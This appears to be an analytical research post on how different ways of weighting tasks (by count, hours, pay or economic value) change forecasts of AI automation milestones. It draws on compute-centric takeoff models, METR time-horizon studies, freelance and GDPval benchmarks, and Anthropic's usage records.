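In the toy model, AI's share of tasks rises 80 percentage points in eight years, so ten points take about a year. This conversion works only if the share rises fairly evenly with each order of magnitude of compute. In the model's code, the rise is nearly even. With the best-guess inputs, AI reaches 50% at about 10<sup>33.7</sup> FLOP, so ten points take about 14 months below that level and 11 months above it.

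Feedback shortens these times. Ten percentage points take an average of seven or eight months in the best-guess run and about four months in the median run. Progress also accelerates, so ten points take longer near 20% than near 100%.

Realistic changes in weights are usually smaller than ten points here. The nine-point gap between the exposed shares of labour and pay in Bouquet and Sheffi's data came almost entirely from manual work, which Davidson mostly leaves out. Among cognitive tasks alone, the exposed share is about 78% of labour and 81% of pay. A three-point gap moves the date by about four months in the toy model and less than two in the median run. Exposure is only a rough guide to automation, but the small gap suggests that Davidson would have got similar dates by weighting cognitive tasks by hours.

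### Counting only AI research

Restricting the list of tasks to AI research has a larger effect. The median time from 20% to 100% automation is 2.9 years for tasks in the general economy and 4.3 years for AI software and hardware research. Both figures come from the same simulations, so the 1.4-year difference comes from which tasks Davidson counts, not from a different view of how fast AI improves.

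It may seem odd that research takes longer, since he gives weight to the possibility that research is easier to automate. The reason is that the two clocks start at different times. Suppose AI can do 20% of research tasks in year 0 and all of them 4.3 years later. It reaches 20% of the general economy in year 1.9 and 100% in year 4.8. Research gets there first at both ends, but the economy's clock runs for only 2.9 years because it starts when AI is already doing much of the research and progress is fast. (The start years are invented to fit the two medians.)

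In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guesses that by the time AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks in the economy, it will have automated 20% to 40% of those in AI research. He estimates this would make research progress 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast.

Uncertainty about the technology still matters much more than the choice of task list. When the list covers tasks from the general economy, going from 20% to 100% automation takes 0.8 years at the 10th percentile of the runs and 12.5 years at the 90th.

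### Weights as part of the machinery

Researchers can change the weights in an exposure index without changing anything else. Davidson's model doesn't allow this, because the value of the automated tasks also determines how much AI adds to output and therefore to investment.

If a count of tasks showed AI passing 20% at 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP instead of 10<sup>32</sup>, the gap to AGI would widen from four orders of magnitude to five, and the toy model would give ten years instead of eight. AGI would still arrive in the same year, because only the 20% point would have moved. But entering the wider gap in the full model would bring AGI forward, because AI would contribute more to the economy and to research at an earlier stage. A forecaster who prefers another weighting should therefore run the model with economic values and convert the results afterwards.

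Davidson acknowledges as weaknesses that the share of tasks AI can perform is hard to measure in practice and that AI will help create new tasks. His companion post gives the example of 1700, when most people farmed. Machines may since have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people performed then, using methods that come nowhere near automating all of them. Someone using weights from 1700 would have seen an 80% milestone pass without AGI being close. Weights from 2020 could mislead in the same way if AI takes decades to cross the gap, but less so if it takes three years.

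### What has happened since 2023

Effective compute has grown about twice as fast as in the toy model. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) cites a trend of compute for leading AI systems doubling roughly every six months, or 0.6 orders of magnitude a year. *GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, cites estimates that better algorithms add about 0.4 a year. Together they make one order of magnitude a year. At that rate, a gap of four orders of magnitude takes four years to close even without help from AI, and ten percentage points correspond to about six months.

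The faster pace would also bring AGI eight to ten years earlier than the 2043 median, with the same weights and the same requirement for AGI. According to *GATE*, the largest training run at the start of 2025 had used about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. At one order of magnitude a year, developers would reach 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP in about 2035, or 2033 if improvements in algorithms since 2020 are counted. The pace may not last, because a single training run can't keep taking a larger share of the world's chips, but the calculation also leaves out any feedback from AI, which could speed up progress.

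The requirement now looks too high. With the best-guess inputs, AI in the model's code automates nothing below 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP, which developers would reach in about 2027 by the same arithmetic. Yet Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI already affected 14% of all work in mid-2026, and AI laboratories have begun to measure how much of their own research it can do. Affecting work isn't the same as automating it, but it's hard to believe that the automated share was still zero. At the current pace, lowering the requirement by an order of magnitude brings AGI forward by a year.

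### Equal weights for every task

*GATE* builds on Davidson's approach but treats all tasks alike. Work is a continuum of tasks that enter production in the same way, so "half of tasks" means half by count. Epoch's researchers keep AI's share at a starting value until effective compute reaches a threshold. From there it rises in a straight line with each order of magnitude:

**share of tasks = starting share + (1 − starting share) × fraction of the gap crossed**

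Effective compute here accounts for letting a system think for longer. Users choose the inputs and run their own simulations, in which the model calculates how much society should invest in AI.

GATE's default starting share of automated tasks is 10%, with a range of 5% to 20%, based on two pieces of indirect evidence. Spending on computing rose from nothing to about 0.1% of world output by the 2000s, which in GATE's equations implies that computers had automated about 10% of tasks. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2019 that the task content of production had changed by about 10% between 1987 and 2017.

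According to the first piece of evidence, the automated tasks make up 10% of all tasks by count but only about 0.1% of spending. The 10% figure is compatible with Davidson's view in 2023 that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks, because he weighted tasks by their value in 2020. By then, people earned little from work that computers had taken over long before.

GATE's default requirement for full automation is 10<sup>36.5</sup> FLOP, with a range from 10<sup>33</sup> to 10<sup>41</sup>, based on Cotra's estimates. New automation begins at about 10<sup>30.6</sup> FLOP, six orders of magnitude lower. Each order of magnitude adds 15 percentage points of automation, compared with 20 in Davidson's best guess.

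Within these ranges, raising the starting share from 5% to 20%, as a change of weights might, brings the 50% milestone forward by about 0.6 orders of magnitude, or seven months at the recent pace, but doesn't change the date of full automation in the formula. Raising the requirement for the hardest tasks from its lowest value to its highest delays full automation by eight orders of magnitude, which is eight years at the recent pace and sixteen at the toy model's.

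Epoch's researchers say that GATE doesn't distinguish manual from cognitive tasks and doesn't allow for new tasks. In the model, a task that needs a robot is therefore just one that needs more compute, and nobody can use the model to find out how much the date of full automation would change if manual work counted for less.

### When the hardest tasks have no limit

Davidson and Epoch's researchers both assume that some finite amount of compute is enough for every task. Korinek and Suh ask what happens if no finite amount is enough for all of them. They break work into "atomistic" tasks, much smaller than those in O*NET. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling theories, preparing slides and reading students' faces. Using such small tasks partly solves the problem of new tasks, because a new activity such as writing prompts for AI only recombines small tasks that people already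 did. But nobody has a list of atomistic tasks, so researchers can't count them or look up their wages.

Korinek and Suh infer the share of tasks that machines can already do from workers' share of income. They set it at 60.8%, the value at which their model gives workers 66% of income. This is far above GATE's 10% because it includes everything capital does, even the work of ordinary machines.

Each task has a complexity, which they interpret as the compute a machine needs to perform it. The most complex task that machines can handle rises exponentially, as in Moore's law, the observation that chips double in performance about every two years. Whether machines ever reach 100% then depends on how complexity is distributed:

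- In the business-as-usual scenario, complexity has no upper limit. Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, so some always remain.
- In two AGI scenarios, complexity has a maximum, because the human brain has finite computing power. Machines reach it after 20 years in the baseline scenario and after 5 in the aggressive one.
- In the "bout of automation" scenario, machines quickly take over a large share of tasks, but a long tail remains, perhaps for legal or cultural reasons.

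The 20 and 5 years are assumptions that Korinek and Suh took from a guess by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton in May 2023, so these figures aren't independent evidence about when AGI will arrive. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek calls the distribution of task complexity the key difference between the scenarios.

Their formulas make it easy to test how much weights matter in each case. The table gives years from the start. In the fourth column, tasks that machines can't yet do count twice as much as in a simple count, so machines must do 95% of tasks to reach a 90% milestone.

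| Scenario | 80% of tasks | 90% of tasks | 90%, if remaining tasks count double | 100% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 67 | 137 | 206 | Never |
| Baseline AGI | 9.8 | 14.9 | 17.4 | 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | 2.4 | 3.7 | 4.4 | 5 |

The same change of weights delays the 90% milestone by eight months in the aggressive scenario, two and a half years in the baseline scenario and 69 years under business as usual. Weights matter most when the remaining tasks are automated slowly. If full automation never happens in a scenario, changing the weights can't produce a date for it as long as every weight stays above zero.

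It is unclear which distribution is closest to reality. The brain is finite, which is a good reason to expect a limit for cognitive tasks but little evidence of how far away that limit is. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson notes that humans have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzees, which suggests that the last tasks might need little extra compute. He explains that they might also need a lot, because AI does best where data is plentiful, answers are easy to check and mistakes do little harm. It could therefore do 20% of tasks long before it can do those that lack these advantages. The comparison with chimpanzees doesn't account for this, because it treats intelligence as a single scale.

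In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can collapse before every task is automated. Workers lose their scarcity value once the automated share of tasks exceeds capital's share of the combined supply of capital and labour. With the model's starting values, this threshold is about 82% of tasks. In the aggressive scenario, wages collapse after about three years, two years before full automation. In the bout-of-automation scenario, they also collapse but begin to recover around year nine, when enough new capital has built up to make workers scarce again in the tasks that only people can do.

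## Tests of AI on samples of tasks

Growth models and compute models assume a path for AI's share of tasks. Researchers can also measure that share by testing AI systems on a sample of tasks. They can't test every task, so their choice of tasks sets the weights. If 60 of a test's 100 tasks involve software, software makes up 60% of the score, whatever its share of the economy. Anyone with the detailed results can reweight the tasks afterwards, but tasks outside the sample still have a weight of zero.

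### Thousands of tasks, rated by workers

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested AI on an unusually broad sample of tasks in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They had GPT-4 pick out, from O*NET's list of 18,786 tasks, the 11,768 for which a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%. GPT-5 then wrote examples of each task as short texts containing all the necessary information. Workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation checked that the examples were realistic, estimated how long each would take a person, and rated answers from five AI models without knowing that AI had written them.

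The results cover 6,648 tasks, 41 models and 60,845 ratings. On a nine-point scale, a 7 meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits, an 8 that it was as good as an average worker's, and a 9 that it was better. The models scored at least 7 on 60% of attempts, at least 8 on 49.7%, and 9 on 27%.

These averages weight tasks roughly equally. Each task supplies one or two examples, so a task that workers do every hour counts about as much as one they do once a year. But the occupations count very unequally, with management supplying 10.7% of the ratings, legal work 1% and farming 0.3%.

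Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks that take people an hour and a half rose from 60% to above 70%. Across task lengths, success rates rose by 7.9 to 10 percentage points a year. Mertens and colleagues expect success rates to reach 88% to 97% by 2030 if this pace continues, depending on the length of the task. They regard this as an upper bound, because growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms may slow.

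### How far new weights could move the date

Success differs between groups of occupations, which O*NET calls job families.

| Job family | Share of ratings | Success rate | Average length of an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 1.0% | 49.8% | 10.1 hours |
| Life, physical and social science | 6.2% | 54.8% | 16.3 hours |
| Computer and mathematical | 9.5% | 55.6% | 20.2 hours |
| Management | 10.7% | 56.0% | 16.8 hours |
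| Office and administrative support | 9.3% | 63.9% | 3.2 hours |
| Healthcare support | 1.7% | 68.0% | 1.3 hours |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 1.5% | 69.0% | 5.1 hours |

Legal work has the lowest rate of all 22 families and repair work the highest. Any weighted average of the families falls between these two rates, so two forecasters' averages can differ by at most 19.2 points, or 1.9 to 2.4 years of progress at 7.9 to 10 points a year. The difference would be that large only if one forecaster counted only legal work and the other only repair work. Weighting all 22 families equally raises the average from 60% to 62%, a difference of about three months.

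This limit applies only to reweighting whole families. Weighting individual examples by how long they take is a different change, and the fitted curve in the paper gives its effect. The curve uses log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For the best models, the log-odds rise by 0.411 a year and fall by 0.308 each time a task gets ten times longer. A longer task therefore reaches any given success rate later than a shorter one by

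**delay in years ≈ (0.308 / 0.411) × log<sub>10</sub>(longer time / shorter time)**

A task that is ten times as long arrives about nine months later, whether the required success rate is 60% or 90%.

The median example takes 2.75 hours, but a few very long examples raise the mean to 10.6 hours. If the lengths follow a lognormal distribution, a standard curve for quantities with a few very large values, examples longer than about 41 hours account for half of all the hours. That threshold is 15 times the median length, so weighting examples by hours instead of counting them equally makes the forecast date for a milestone ten or eleven months later. By the same formula, AI reaches 90% success on the median example around the end of 2028 and on a 41-hour example late in 2029.

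A task's share of work time depends on how long the task takes and how often workers do it. Mertens and colleagues asked workers about both, whereas Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had to infer the lengths from a language model's rankings. Combining workers' answers to the two questions would give a better estimate of time shares than earlier researchers had, although the lengths are for examples that GPT-5 invented.

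The success rate depends more on the required quality of the work than on the job family. It falls from 60% when the work only has to be usable to 27% when it has to be better than an average worker's. This 33-point drop is far larger than the difference in success rates between legal and repair work.

### The tasks left out

GPT-4's screening removed 7,018 tasks, or 37% of the list, many of them mainly physical. If AI could do none of the removed tasks, the 60% success rate would fall to 38% of all O*NET tasks, and the projection for 2030 would fall from 88–97% to 55–61%. A forecaster who counted every task equally would then expect AI to pass the 50% milestone by 2030, but AI could not reach 80% even if it did every task in the sample perfectly. The two-year limit on reweighting does not apply here, because it covers only tasks that AI attempted.

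The screening also explains why repair work has a higher success rate than law. Most tasks in the sample are only partly textual, and the examples test the textual part. An AI system can write a good plan for fixing a boiler without being able to fix it. Weighting the families by employment could therefore be misleading, since it would give more weight to large manual occupations, whose success rates are high because the test leaves out their hardest work.

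Each example had to fit in a prompt, so the tests also left out work that involves opening and editing files, finding information independently or going back and forth with a colleague. The success rates are good evidence about self-contained writing and analysis, but weaker evidence about whole jobs.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of tasks AI can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The researchers timed skilled people on most of the tasks and had AI agents attempt each one about eight times. For each AI system, they then fitted a curve relating its success rate to the time people needed. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success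 rate.

An AI with a two-hour horizon can still fail at tasks shorter than two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between an hour and a half and three hours long, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Some of the tasks are variants of one another, so Kwa and colleagues weighted each task by 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 variants then counts four times as much as a task with no variants, instead of 16 times. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, and this trend hardly changed when they weighted all tasks equally.

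The exponential trend limits how much most changes of weights can matter. If two weightings give horizons that differ by a constant factor, the dates at which they reach a target differ by

**delay ≈ doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>(longer horizon / shorter horizon)**

Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. At the pace they assume, AI would reach a one-month horizon (167 working hours) 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving o1's horizon would delay that by 0.6 years, but doubling the doubling time would delay it by another 4.8 years. A forecaster should therefore worry more about weights that favour tasks on which AI improves slowly than about weights that make it look uniformly worse.

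#### When the sample changed

In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks in its sample from 170 to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Older models did worse on the new sample and newer ones did better. The estimated time horizon fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

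Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes in METR's old sample and 320 minutes in the new one. Reaching a one-month horizon from there would take about 28 months at the old pace and 21 at the new one, and nearly all of the difference comes from the faster doubling. METR changed the sample to improve the test, not to study weights, but the new mix of tasks still moved the forecast date about half a year earlier.

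Some results depend on very few tasks. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 tasks fell in the one-to-four-hour range that mattered most for progress in 2025, so solving one or two more of them could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. Most of the 14 were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning problems, which AI companies have commercial reasons to train for. In effect, the sample gives large weight to work that developers are trying hard to automate.

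The human task times are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler recalculated the horizons while allowing for errors in these times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. By the formula, a factor of 2.3 shifts a forecast by about four months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

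Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that as the current pace in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. If that pace holds, they will reach a one-month horizon around September 2027. If the horizon instead doubles every seven months, they would reach it around June 2028. The pace could also rise if AI speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests this may already be happening at that company.

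### Horizons in other kinds of work

Software suits this kind of test because a computer can check the answers. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of work and found similar exponential growth in time horizons, from very different starting points. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

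Using a computer through its screen is an extreme case. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) puts horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's main figures, growing at about the same rate. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so computer use would trail software by about 19 to 24 months if horizons double every 3.6 months, or 37 to 46 months if they double every seven. Moving weight between the two kinds of work could shift a forecast by at most this delay, because a mixture would give a date in between.

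AI's measured time horizon also depends on whose hours METR counts. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of METR's own software to fix the same problems. AI did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. A task that takes a newcomer eight hours may thus take an experienced employee between half an hour and an hour and a half. If horizons keep growing at the current pace, measuring them in the experienced employee's hours delays a given milestone by 8 to 15 months.

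Tasks without a clear answer are harder still. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as changing surroundings or resources that an agent can use only once. Among tasks of the same length, each extra point lowered success by about eight percentage points. Success improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the others, which suggests that messiness delays automation but does not permanently prevent it. However, the average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, so applying this finding to research is an extrapolation.

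The November update included some tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new tests of AI, and that its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The weight given to such tasks could greatly change forecasts of when AI research will be automated. Software horizons are a good guide if choosing what to study is a small part of the work, but they could give a date that is much too early if that choice limits everything else.

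Records from AI companies support the same conclusion. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compares horizons at an 80% success rate. Horizons estimated from METR's trend are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own staff's work, and 41 times as long as Google's. At 3.6 months per doubling, gaps of that size amount to a delay of about a year and a half. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies. If that continued, the delay would keep growing.

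### From a horizon to a share of work

A horizon doesn't give the share of tasks AI can do, so it isn't yet an automation milestone. To get that share, some forecasters combine METR's trend with estimates of how long O*NET tasks take, and work out what share is shorter than the horizon. The result depends heavily on whether they count tasks or hours.

Suppose a company has 80 tasks that take four hours each and 20 that take eighty hours each, and its staff do every task once. If AI can do every task up to its horizon and none beyond it, an AI with a four-hour horizon can do 80% of the tasks. But those tasks take only 320 of the company's 1,920 hours of work, or 17%.

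AI has therefore passed the 50% milestone if every task counts equally, but if tasks are weighted by hours, it won't pass until it can do the eighty-hour tasks. Its time horizon has to become 20 times as long, which takes 4.3 doublings. That would take about 16 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or 30 months if it doubles every seven.

The result also depends on how often people do each task. If the staff did every short task ten times a year and every long one once, the short tasks would take 3,200 hours out of 4,800. A four-hour horizon would then cover 67% of the hours, so the share covered would already be past 50% under both weightings.

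A more realistic version uses the task lengths that workers reported to Mertens and colleagues. The table uses the same lognormal distribution as before, with a median of 2.75 hours and a mean of 10.6 hours, and again counts each example once.

| Time horizon | Share of examples that are shorter | Share of hours in those examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 27% | 1% |
| 4 hours | 59% | 8% |
| 8 hours | 74% | 16% |
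| 27 hours | 92% | 40% |
| 167 hours (one month) | 99% | 80% |

The best public models passed the median task length of 2.75 hours in 2025. If tasks are weighted by hours, the halfway point is the 41-hour example, which the models would reach in early 2027 at the current pace. Going from 2.75 to 41 hours requires 3.9 doublings, which would take 14 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months, or 27 months if each takes seven.

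The required success rate can change these shares as much as the weights can. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success are four to six times shorter than those at 50%. A model with a four-hour horizon at 50% might have a horizon of about 50 minutes at 80%. By count, the four-hour horizon covers 59% of the examples and the 50-minute horizon covers 23%. Two forecasters using the same model, list and weights could therefore report that AI can do about 60% or about 20% of tasks in the same year, depending on the success rate they require.

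Treating the horizon as a cut-off also exaggerates the gap between counting tasks and counting hours. Mertens and colleagues found that success on ordinary work falls only gradually as tasks get longer. Weighting their examples by length lowers the success rate from 60% to about 53%. They estimate that success falls four times as steeply in METR's data. With that slope, the same weighting would lower the rate to about 32%.

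The difference in dates is much smaller. In the survey by Mertens and colleagues, the length of task that AI can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, so 3.9 doublings take ten or eleven months, compared with 14 months at METR's pace. Success rates fall only slightly as tasks get longer, so a small improvement in AI adds a lot to the length of task it can handle. Mertens and colleagues warn that a nearly flat curve can produce very short doubling times even if AI barely improves, so they prefer to track success rates.

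When AI can do a task depends on more than the task's length. Epoch AI's newsletter gives one employee's forecasts for three parts of the job. Rebuilding the website for an economic model would take a person several days, and the employee gives AI an even chance of doing it by late 2027. Moving a finished article from Google Docs to two websites takes the employee two hours, but the forecast is later, mid-2028, because AI is bad at operating a computer through the screen. A forecast based only on length would put these two tasks in the opposite order.

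### Scoring freelance projects by number and by money

Tests made from paid projects let researchers compare ways of weighting tasks, because each project has a price. In SWE-Lancer, a test that Kwa and colleagues describe, AI attempts about 1,400 freelance programming jobs worth over $1 million in total. A $5,000 feature counts the same as a $50 fix if researchers score by the number of jobs completed, but a hundred times as much if they score by payment.

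The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, including architecture, video animation, product design and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it has 240 projects from 23 fields, which took professionals over 6,000 hours and cost more than $140,000. Scale Labs, which helped to develop the test, reports four main measures, including one by number and one by money. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. "Dollars earned" is the total price of those projects. The two are related by

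**share of money = automation rate × (average price of completed projects ÷ average price of all projects)**

The prices are very uneven. Scale AI gives a median project of about 11.5 hours and $200, but the totals imply averages of about 25 hours and $580. If AI could do exactly the cheaper half of the projects, its automation rate would be 50%, but it would earn at most 17% of the money, because those 120 projects cost at most $200 each, or $24,000 in total. Similarly, the shorter half of the projects contains at most 23% of the hours. These limits assume that AI becomes able to do the cheapest or shortest projects first. They are not predictions, because AI might do better on some expensive projects than on cheap ones.

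*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) reported that the best agent in October 2025 completed six of 240 projects, an automation rate of 2.5%. If all six had the median price, the agent would have earned less than 1% of the projects' total price. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newest models complete substantially more of the projects, so the 2.5% figure is out of date.

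The formula from Mertens and colleagues predicts that the best models of October 2025 would succeed at about two-thirds of written tasks as long as the median freelance project. The best agent succeeded at only one in forty of the real freelance projects. The rates differ because the real projects often require 3D models, video or several files that work together, and because the work has to be good enough for a paying client to accept.

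Here the choice of sample matters far more than the weights within one sample. A forecaster who weighted written tasks and freelance projects equally would have put AI at about 35% in late 2025. The figure would have been about 60% with 90% of the weight on written tasks, and about 9% with 90% on freelance projects. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much of the economy resembles each sample.

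### GDPval and the choice of occupations by pay

OpenAI's GDPval compares AI's work with that of experienced professionals in 44 US occupations, which OpenAI chose for their large total pay. An occupation's total pay doesn't necessarily determine how much it counts toward the score. If every occupation supplies the same number of tasks, one with a wage bill of $200 billion affects the score as much as one with a wage bill of $50 billion. A researcher who wanted to weight occupations by wages would still have to apply those weights to the results.

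By February 2026, according to Epoch AI's newsletter, GPT-5.2 had matched the professionals on GDPval and Claude Opus 4.6 had probably passed them. Yet AI's effects on the economy were still modest. The newsletter's author concludes that GDPval has failed as an early indicator of automation, because tests need tasks that are tidy and easy to grade, while real work depends on a messy context. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, also published by Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) make a similar point about GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. They expect AI that scores higher on these tests to be more useful in practice, but consider the tasks too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can do a whole job.

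Reweighting can't correct for the parts of each job that the test leaves out, because there are no results for them. Slow adoption could also explain some of the gap between the scores and AI's effect on the economy. Parity on GDPval is strong evidence that AI can produce many of the documents that professionals produce, but much weaker evidence that it could do the work that takes up half of their hours or accounts for half of their pay.

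Pay may also influence which tasks AI learns first. The newsletter compares software, which has about 1.7 million US jobs with a median salary of $133,000, to writing, which has about 350,000 jobs at around $70,000. Software has about five times as many workers and, if the median salary is close to the average, about nine times the total pay. If AI companies focus on the most lucrative work, as the author expects, milestones weighted by wages will tend to arrive before those weighted by workers.

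### Equal weights for ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, weights ten cognitive abilities equally and uses no economic data. GPT-5 scored 57%, including a zero for storing new long-term memories. Doubling that ability's weight and rescaling would lower the score to 52%, and removing the ability would raise it to 63%. Scores rose by 30 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so this 11-point range equals about eleven months of progress at that pace. Using economic weights would be a larger change, but it would require knowing how much each ability contributes to each job. That contribution may depend on other abilities, since an employee who can't remember last week's instructions may be of little use even if they are good at mathematics.

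That problem affects how scores are combined as well as how they are weighted. Under equal weights, an AI system with perfect scores in nine of ten abilities but no long-term memory would score 90%. If most jobs require long-term memory, the system might be able to do far less than 90% of the work. No fixed set of weights would show this, because a weighted average always lets high scores in some abilities offset a low score in another.

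## Records of AI use at work and in AI laboratories

Records of AI use show which tasks people give AI in their own work, whereas exposure ratings are opinions about what AI could speed up, and tests cover only tasks that somebody prepared in advance. The raters behind *GPTs are GPTs* judged that a language model alone could halve the time needed to authorise drug refills. But in a 2026 study of Anthropic's records, the company's Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory found nobody using its Claude models for this. They suggest that legal limits, special software and the need for a person to check the results can delay the use of AI for tasks it could speed up. A milestone based on records of use will therefore usually come later than one based on what AI can do.

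### Why a share of conversations is not a share of work

Much of this evidence comes from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports in which Claude sorts anonymised samples of its own conversations by O*NET task. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) covers a million conversations from the chat service Claude.ai and a million records from Anthropic's API, which businesses use to connect Claude to their own software. Both samples come from one week in November 2025.

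Computer and mathematical tasks, mostly coding, made up 34% of the conversations and 46% of the API records. Software developers hold just over 1% of US jobs, so counting conversations gives coding far more weight than counting workers would.

Software's share also depends on which conversations are counted. On Claude.ai, 46% of conversations were for work, 35% for personal matters and 19% for coursework. Requests for help with developing and debugging software made up 14.8% of all conversations but about 21% of work conversations, because 64% of them were for work. Weighting by time has a smaller effect. Claude estimated that a person would need 3.3 hours for the average software request and 3.1 hours for the average request of any kind, which raises software's share from 14.8% to 15.8%.

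Even when records cover only work conversations, they leave out the times people did a task without AI, so a task's share of the conversations isn't its share of work. Suppose people debug programs 90,000 times in a week and write 200 grant applications. If Claude helps with 900 of the debugging jobs and 100 of the applications, debugging makes up 90% of the conversations, but people used AI for only 1% of debugging jobs and half of the applications. Forecasters need to know how often people use AI for each task, which they can't calculate from conversation counts alone.

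Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also warn that one conversation can cover several O*NET tasks, and that the length of one task instance doesn't show how much of the week people spend on the task. A task's share of conversations can also fall while people use AI more for that task. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that the ten most common tasks made up 24% of Claude.ai's use in November and less in February. People may have used Claude as much as before for those ten tasks and more for others.

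### Observed exposure

Massenkoff and McCrory combine records of use with ratings and time shares in a measure they call observed exposure. They count a task as covered if the 2023 ratings say that language models could speed it up and if enough people use Claude for it at work. They give full credit for use in which Claude does the task and half credit for use in which it assists a person. Within each job, they weight tasks by time, using the shares that Tamkin and McCrory got from a language model. In outline:

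**observed exposure = sum over covered tasks of time share × (automated share of use + ½ × assistive share of use)**

Computer programmers have the highest score, at 75%, and data entry workers score 67%. The average across all computer and mathematical occupations is 33%, although 94% of their work is within reach of language models according to the 2023 ratings. Observed exposure averages 22% in cognitive occupations, 1% in other occupations and 14% overall. Korinek and colleagues start their scenarios from the overall figure.

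Some evidence suggests that observed exposure captures something the ratings do not. The US government's forecast of an occupation's job growth to 2034 is 0.6 points lower for every 10 points of observed exposure. This relationship is slight, but it does not appear with the 2023 ratings alone. These are forecasts, though, and Massenkoff and McCrory found no clear rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers.

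The half credit for assistive use is a choice, and its effect depends on how much of Claude's use is assistive. In November 2025, Appel and colleagues classed 45% of Claude.ai conversations as automated and 52% as assistive, while about three-quarters of API use was automated. The table shows how the overall 14% would change if either mix applied to all covered work.

| Credit for assistive use | If the mix is as on Claude.ai | If the mix is as in the API |
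|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 12% |
| Half | 14% | 14% |
| Full | 19% | 16% |

Giving full rather than half credit therefore adds two to five percentage points. If the share of work affected rises steadily from 14% in mid-2026 to the 2030 levels in the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, a five-point rise takes almost three years in the modest scenario and about six months in the extreme one.

The cut-off for thin use can make the score understate or overstate how much people use AI. Cooks, lifeguards, motorcycle mechanics and others who make up 30% of workers score zero, even if a few of them use Claude. But once a task passes the cut-off, all the time people spend on it counts as covered. If lawyers used Claude for one contract in fifty and that was enough to pass, every hour of contract review would count. With observed exposure at 14%, people could therefore be using AI for much less than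 14% of their work.

Relying on one company's records probably lowers the score, since a task that people do only with ChatGPT or Gemini counts as uncovered. The score also depends on who uses Claude, and many of its customers write software. Product changes can also alter the records. Between August and November 2025, the assistive share of Claude.ai conversations rose by five percentage points, and Appel and colleagues suggest that new features such as file creation and memory may have contributed. Because assistive use gets only half credit, such a shift slightly lowers observed exposure even if Claude has become more capable.

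### Adding time and success

Appel and colleagues started with a simpler measure, the share of a job's tasks that appear at all in records of Claude use. In Anthropic's earlier work, 36% of jobs had some Claude use for at least a quarter of their tasks. The figure is now 49%, but it combines several reports and counts every task that appeared in any of them, so it can only rise as reports are added.

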